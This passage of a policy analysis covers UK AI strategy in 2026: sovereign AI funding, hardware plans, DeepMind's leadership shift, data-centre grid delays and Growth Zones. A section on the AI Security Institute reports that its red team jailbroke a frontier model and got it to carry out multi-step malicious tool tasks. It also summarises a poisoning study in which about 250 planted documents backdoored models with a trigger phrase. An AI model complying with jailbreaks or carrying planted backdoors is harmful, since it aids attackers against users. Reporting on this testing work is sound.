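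The government's two main programmes came before the order. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund on 16 April 2026 at the offices of Wayve, a British self-driving company (Kendall, 2026, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). The October 2026 Budget added £60 million. The fund buys shares in British AI companies and offers them time on public supercomputers, research grants and help winning public contracts, according to *Sovereign AI Fund* (Narayan, 2026).

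The Sovereign AI Fund's best-known investment is Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. Silver wants to build systems that learn mainly by trial and error instead of from human writing. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first round from investors including Sequoia, Lightspeed, Nvidia, EQT and the Sovereign AI Fund, according to TechRepublic's *UK Government Announces Plans to Grow National AI Infrastructure*.

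This is the closest Britain has come to the homegrown frontier laboratory in Clifford's Action Plan. It passes the location test and, unlike DeepMind, has no parent company in California. But the round was larger than the whole fund, so the government can only have been a minority investor. Three of the four private investors named are American. A public shareholding might give ministers some warning of a foreign takeover, and the National Security and Investment Act might let them block one.

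Cosine, another company in the fund's portfolio, is working on something narrower and more immediately useful, a coding model called Lumen Sovereign, which it is training on computers in Britain. When it announced the project, Cosine aimed to deliver the model in late 2026. BT, Lloyds, NatWest, BAE Systems and Babcock are among the organisations helping to shape it, and the Alan Turing Institute is also involved. RUSI reported that the coalition described the project as Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

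Promising a "frontier" model is ambitious, because Fable 5 was a leading coding model and Anthropic has far more money and computing power than Cosine. But banks and defence companies may accept a somewhat weaker model if they can run it on their own machines and nobody abroad can withdraw it. Cosine's partners also know which programming tasks matter to them, so the company can concentrate on those. For this market, Lumen Sovereign has to beat the best open-weight models, which banks could already use instead.

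### How the AI Hardware Plan works

The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) came out on 8 June, four days before the American order. Its headline figure of £1.1 billion includes public and private money. About two thirds of it, £750 million, is for a single supercomputer that will use several types of chip and join the AI Research Resource. The plan also includes £120 million for developing and testing new hardware and £80 million for skills. Up to £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank will back a venture fund run by Playground Global, an American firm.

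Ministers set aside £400 million of the £750 million for specialised chips, including a £150 million advance market commitment. This is a promise to buy a product that is not yet ready, provided it performs as specified. A start-up can then show investors that it has a customer, and the buyer avoids paying for a chip that fails. With a grant, the government would pay for the research whether or not it produced a usable chip.

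The commitment covers new chips for inference. These chips only have to run finished models, so they can be cheaper and use less power than general-purpose AI chips. Ministers planned to award the money in summer 2026 and spend the other £250 million on more specialised hardware later. Hazell named two British start-ups, Fractile and OLIX, as possible winners. The plan presents this as an opportunity for hardware companies in general, "including the strong pipeline of UK firms", so a foreign company could presumably win too.

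An order of £150 million is modest in this industry. At £36,000 each, the top price DSIT gave for an Nvidia H100, it would buy about 4,200 chips, fewer than the 5,400 in Isambard-AI. A first customer matters mostly as proof that a chip works on real tasks, and Fractile or OLIX would still need much larger orders from cloud companies, most of which are American. Success would give Britain some of the leverage Narayan wanted over these companies, but the British chipmaker would also depend on their orders.

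The plan will also add little to Britain's computing power before 2030, when the new supercomputer is due to start running. Private companies are adding some capacity sooner. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, promised about £1.7 billion to bring its British capacity to 65 megawatts by 2027, about 1% of the government's 6-gigawatt target for 2030.

### The AI Security Institute

Britain's most distinctive asset in frontier AI is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests other people's models. It grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with £100 million, and became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it and told it to concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons rather than bias or free speech. The October 2026 Budget gave it another £120 million.

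The institute's test of Fable 5 shows what early access allows. Xander Davies, who leads its red team (staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses), wrote on 9 June that the team had found a jailbreak within a few hours. The jailbreak drew harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task with software tools. The institute described this as "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests (SiliconANGLE (2026)). Three weeks later Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, which is compatible with the institute's statement because the institute had claimed only progress towards one.

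SiliconANGLE reported a belief that this finding had prompted the American order, but Anthropic's later account names only the Amazon report.

The institute also does basic research. In October 2025 it published a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that a developer will later use for training. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. An attacker may therefore need a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data, which would make poisoning a large model much easier than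 many researchers had assumed.

Supporters say this work gives Britain influence that it could not get by buying chips. Narayan told the House of Commons in May that the institute was one of the only laboratories in the world to engage with all the frontier companies before they released their models (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026)). His claim is hard to check, because in January he declined to say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each given the institute early access to their latest models (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). But the work has had practical benefits, because the institute saw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release and the government used what it learned to advise British companies and regulators on their defences.

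It is harder to find evidence that the institute influences the companies. In the Lords debate on 16 June, one peer pointed out that the institute had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted Parliament to give the institute legal power to delay or stop a release. The minister did not take up the idea and said sector regulators were best placed to deal with the risks.

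Giving the institute legal powers might reduce its access to models. The EU's AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models under the AI Act, but RUSI found that developers were reluctant to grant it because the office is a regulator. The British institute gets access partly because it cannot punish developers. A law could require companies to submit any model they sell in Britain, but they could respond by launching later there or not at all, and Britain would struggle to prevent that given the size of its market.

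The voluntary arrangement failed in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the AI Security Institute the model to test before its launch. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British strategy that relied on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Dacombe (2026) wrote in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* that the AI Security Institute's access had always depended on the "good grace" of American companies, and that British officials suspected the US government now also had a say.

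On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. The reported reversal restored the institute's most important advantage, but the institute now needs the US government's consent as well as the company's.

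## August to December 2026: Google's AI leadership moves and data centres wait for power

On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis told staff that he was giving up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over. Hassabis became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

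*The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains the memos in which Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis explained the change to staff. Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini's development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools. He would report to Pichai as a senior vice president, which left DeepMind without a chief executive of its own. Hassabis wrote that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while".

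Neither memo mentioned that Kavukcuoglu had moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, earlier in the year. Bloomberg reported the move the next day, in an article that also ran in The Straits Times as *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Sebastian Borgeaud, who led an important project on AI coding, had also left Britain for California. According to Bloomberg's sources, having researchers on two continents had slowed decisions and frustrated staff since the 2023 merger. Google was also months late with its most powerful model.

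*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three DeepMind engineers who said that power was moving from London to Mountain View. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of DeepMind's leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

Both accounts can be largely true, because Bloomberg described the people who run Gemini and Google described DeepMind's leadership as a whole. But Gemini is the frontier work, and the person in charge of it now works in California. The August announcement mostly formalised a change that had already happened. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, wrote that oversight of Gemini had moved with Kavukcuoglu, and cited a report that Hassabis had been handing it over for a year.

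Google released its Gemini 4 models that autumn. They are weak evidence on whether bringing the leaders together helped, because Google had said it was already training Gemini 4 before the change.

### What stays in London

Hassabis still works in London and advises Kavukcuoglu from Google's new Platform 37 offices. On 24 November Google announced that it planned to buy 6 Pancras Square in King's Cross (Alessi, 2026, *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross*). The sellers are BNP Paribas' property investment arm and a Canadian public pension fund, according to Business Quarter's *Google agrees purchase of King's Cross headquarters* (2026).

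The building has long been Google's headquarters, according to Business Quarter, so buying it does not in itself bring more researchers to London. It suggests that Google expects to stay. But Google also has advertising and cloud sales staff in London, so the purchase is little evidence of where it will develop Gemini. Microsoft is also making a King's Cross building its main London office, for engineers as well as sales and corporate staff (Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft to take over major King's Cross building*).

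Having DeepMind's chair, Hassabis, in London is useful to the government, though he can now only advise on Gemini. When Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wanted to hear from the leading laboratories in late November, he spoke to Hassabis and to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

London staff also have limited influence. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and in May a group of DeepMind staff in London began trying to form a union. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service. Nolan reports that staff feared American managers would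 be harder to negotiate with after the August change.

### Was DeepMind the wrong champion?

In June 2026 Ross Taylor, an AI researcher formerly at Meta, argued that Britain had treated DeepMind as its national champion and so made it harder for a British-owned model company to emerge. The main reply was that DeepMind had trained the founders of new companies.

British politicians treat DeepMind and its offshoots as British, as did Clifford's Action Plan. Although Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs, Kendall (2026) lists it in *Prepare or decline* among the "groundbreaking British companies" that the government's Sovereign AI programme has supported.

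It is harder to show that this held back a rival. Google could outbid any start-up for researchers in London, and would have done so whatever ministers called DeepMind. Ministers may have felt less need to fund another champion because they thought they already had one, and the Sovereign AI Fund opened twelve years after Google bought DeepMind. But Germany's government had no equivalent company to distract it, and Stanford HAI listed no notable German model in 2025.

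The best evidence for the reply is David Silver's departure from DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Bloomberg reported that Simon Bouton, who oversees DeepMind's operational staff, was planning to join CuspAI, another London start-up. Other people trained at DeepMind have done less for British ownership. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic, as did Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold. They may well have stayed in London, but they still work for an American company. Arthur Mensch built Mistral in France.

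Taylor's critics are probably right that Britain would have fewer capable founders without DeepMind. That does not answer the complaint about government policy, because ministers could have valued DeepMind as an employer and still backed a British-owned competitor much earlier.

### The data centre at Loughton

A new British model company would also need data centre capacity to run its models, and the best-known project to add it ran into trouble in the autumn. Under the plan at the time of President Trump's state visit in September 2025, Nscale, a British company that builds and runs AI data centres, would build and own a site at Loughton in Essex, with Microsoft as its main customer. The site would open in early 2027 with 50MW of computing and could grow to 90MW. The plan involved 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity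 delays*), more than four times as many chips as Isambard-AI has.

Running continuously at 90MW, the site would use as much electricity in a year as about 315,000 homes (Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026)). Grid officials told Nscale that they did not expect to supply the power until the 2030s. On 18 October The Telegraph reported that Microsoft had withdrawn.

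Microsoft said the decision concerned a single site and that it remained committed to working with Nscale. Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said it still intended to build at Loughton, possibly with another source of power.

Loughton is not in an AI Growth Zone, and even at 90MW it would be far below the 500MW minimum for one. The government's promise to move zones up the grid queue therefore did not help the project, although it already had a builder and one of the world's largest technology companies as a customer.

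The 90MW at risk is only 1.5% of Britain's 6GW target for 2030. The setback also seems to have done Nscale little harm. Its contracts are worth more than $103 billion, about 85% of them with Microsoft and Anthropic, and it filed for a US stock-market listing in September. Nscale is British, but its two biggest customers can put their chips wherever power is available soonest.

OpenAI has also paused its British project, Stargate UK. It had planned to take up to 8,000 chips from early 2026, according to the North East Combined Authority's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*. The total could later rise to 31,000 under that plan, according to the UK government's *North East AI Growth Zone taskforce launched*, which names Cobalt Park in North Tyneside as one of the main sites. Cobalt Park is in a Growth Zone, so being in a zone does not guarantee that a customer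 will stay.

### How much of the grid queue is real?

Ofgem, the energy regulator, counts 315 data centres waiting for a grid connection. Together they have asked for 73GW, about 1.6 times Britain's peak demand. That peak, the most electricity the country uses at any one moment, is about 45GW and usually comes on a cold winter evening.

Developers will never build most of the data centres in the queue for a grid connection. A company that wants one data centre can apply at several sites and use whichever gets power first, so a project may appear in the queue more than once. Some applicants have no customer and hope to sell land that is worth more with a connection. Even serious developers ask for the most power they might need, and a data centre usually draws less than that.

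Still, developers would need to build only about a twelfth of the 73GW to meet the government's target for 2030. The immediate problem is that speculative projects can hold places in the queue ahead of those that are ready to build. Removing the speculative projects, as DSIT planned in 2025, is probably the cheapest way for ministers to get more compute built, though it would help less where the network itself is full. Nscale described the problem as London-wide, which suggests that Loughton may be one of those places.

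### What the Growth Zones have delivered

Three of the five zones have made some progress, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*. Progress is most solid in Lanarkshire, where a £300 million financing package is paying to expand an existing data centre and build a second one. The computer maker Dell is also setting up a Scottish base there (Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026)). South Wales has its first publicly announced customer commitment. In the North East, the mayor and the government have agreed a regional skills target.

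Dods mentions no comparable progress in Oxfordshire or North Wales, and an analysis of planning data in August found patchy activity across the zones. The Lanarkshire package is worth about 1% of the £28.2 billion of investment that ministers had credited to all five zones by January. The zones have so far added very little to the compute in the UK, but large data centres take years to build, so slow progress in the first year or two is not a failure.

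The biggest single investment claim was weaker than it sounded. When the government announced the North East zone in September 2025, it cited £10 billion that the American investment firm Blackstone had committed and up to £20 billion more from future partners. Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to ask where the £20 billion came from. EuropeanPowell, a newsletter writer who advised on the group's report, writes in *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026) that DSIT described the figure as an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply.

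Such an estimate shows how much investment the site could hold, but doesn't measure demand from investors. Ten large data centres in the region had already received planning permission six months before the zone existed, and developers had no plans for more. The original announcements did describe the £20 billion as an opportunity, and the £28.2 billion total for all five zones is too small to include both that sum and Blackstone's £10 billion in full. The North East Combined Authority's *AI Growth Zone prospectus*, from May 2026, claims that £10 billion has been committed, with "more expected".

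The government's public reply to the report did not address the £20 billion. Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Datacentre Policy* (2026), citing a Guardian article, reports that a spokesperson said data centres should "deliver benefits for the communities that host them" and that the government welcomed the views of environmental groups. DSIT's answer to the information request is therefore the closest thing to an official explanation, and it largely confirms the criticism.

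The job figures have a similar weakness. In replies obtained by Foxglove, a campaign group, DSIT acknowledged that the developer had supplied the estimate of up to 5,000 jobs for the North East. DSIT scaled that figure down to get 3,400 for Lanarkshire. A minister put the North East's direct jobs at 1,600, with 1,200 of them in construction. That leaves 400 permanent jobs, or one for every £25 million of Blackstone's investment. English councils that host zones may gain more from tax than from jobs, because they can keep all the additional business rates for 25 years.

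Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* focused mainly on access to ministers. Between July 2024 and June 2026, 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met no environmental groups and only two community groups, both after deciding to designate their areas as zones. Businesses were likely to dominate because they are supposed to pay for the zones, but ministers might have anticipated some local opposition if they had heard more from residents. By October, ministers were considering a "covenant" that would require developers to invest in nearby communities (Collins, 2026, *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*).

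### AI policy under Burnham

Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer in the summer of 2026 and closed DSIT in a reorganisation of government. In October, Narayan gave a speech as AI minister, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), which the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published jointly.

The reorganisation brought AI policy closer to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan now attends cabinet, and Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, leads an AI Taskforce that reports directly to Burnham. However, Dods found that the government had not confirmed which department housed the Growth Zone Delivery Unit after the changes.

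Burnham had said he needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI, according to *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026). His tone changed after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that probably used AI. On 30 November he told MPs that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on AI safety.

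The government's new spending followed the same priorities. On 24 October John Healey, the chancellor, announced £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for cyber defences, on top of the new money for the AI Security Institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Security received £415 million in total, about seven times as much as the Sovereign AI Fund. The Treasury also promised support for chip design in Edinburgh and an AI centre in Manchester. The whole package came to more than £600 million, according to Koopman's *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (2026).

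HM Treasury presented the package as a way to reduce Britain's dependence on other countries. Yet its new AI Biosecurity Lab will rely partly on up to £200 million of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, more than three times the addition to the Sovereign AI Fund. The credits let researchers use the companies' models without paying, which is a sensible way to start a laboratory quickly, but an order like the one in June could suddenly make them useless.

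Ministers have also tried to help British companies by buying from them. In August they opened a £100 million competition for AI start-ups that could improve public services (HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026)).

Industry had asked for far more. In an open letter on 28 September, technology executives called for more than £20 billion over five years for computing power, data centres, energy and government contracts (Koopman (2026), in *'Resilience or reliance'*). They also wanted essential infrastructure not to depend on any single AI model, which is the clearest lesson of the June order. Cosine coordinated the letter, and BT, a partner in Cosine's coding model, signed it. Both could benefit from the spending. Other signatories came from the American company HPE and Spain's Telefónica Tech, so some of the money for sovereign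 AI might well go to foreign suppliers.

Kendall, the former technology secretary, made a similar case on 30 November. She wrote that Britain would succeed only if AI was a top priority for the government, and that this "has not been the case so far". She objected that AI no longer had a dedicated department. She wanted an AI minister in every department, a target for buying British technology, and a Sovereign AI Fund closer in size to the British Business Bank. She contrasted the fund with the £6 billion Healey had promised to shipbuilding.

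Even £6 billion would be a small fraction of the $194 billion that Kendall said American venture investors put into AI in 2025.

Google planned to spend up to $205 billion (roughly £155 billion) on capital projects in 2026. At that rate, it would spend as much as the whole Sovereign AI Fund, now £560 million, in about a day and a third, and as much as a year of the £20 billion programme, or £4 billion, in nine or ten days. Google's total covers equipment around the world for search and cloud customers as well as for training models, so Britain would not need to match it to run AI for its own hospitals and banks. A British laboratory would need to raise most of its money privately to compete with Gemini.
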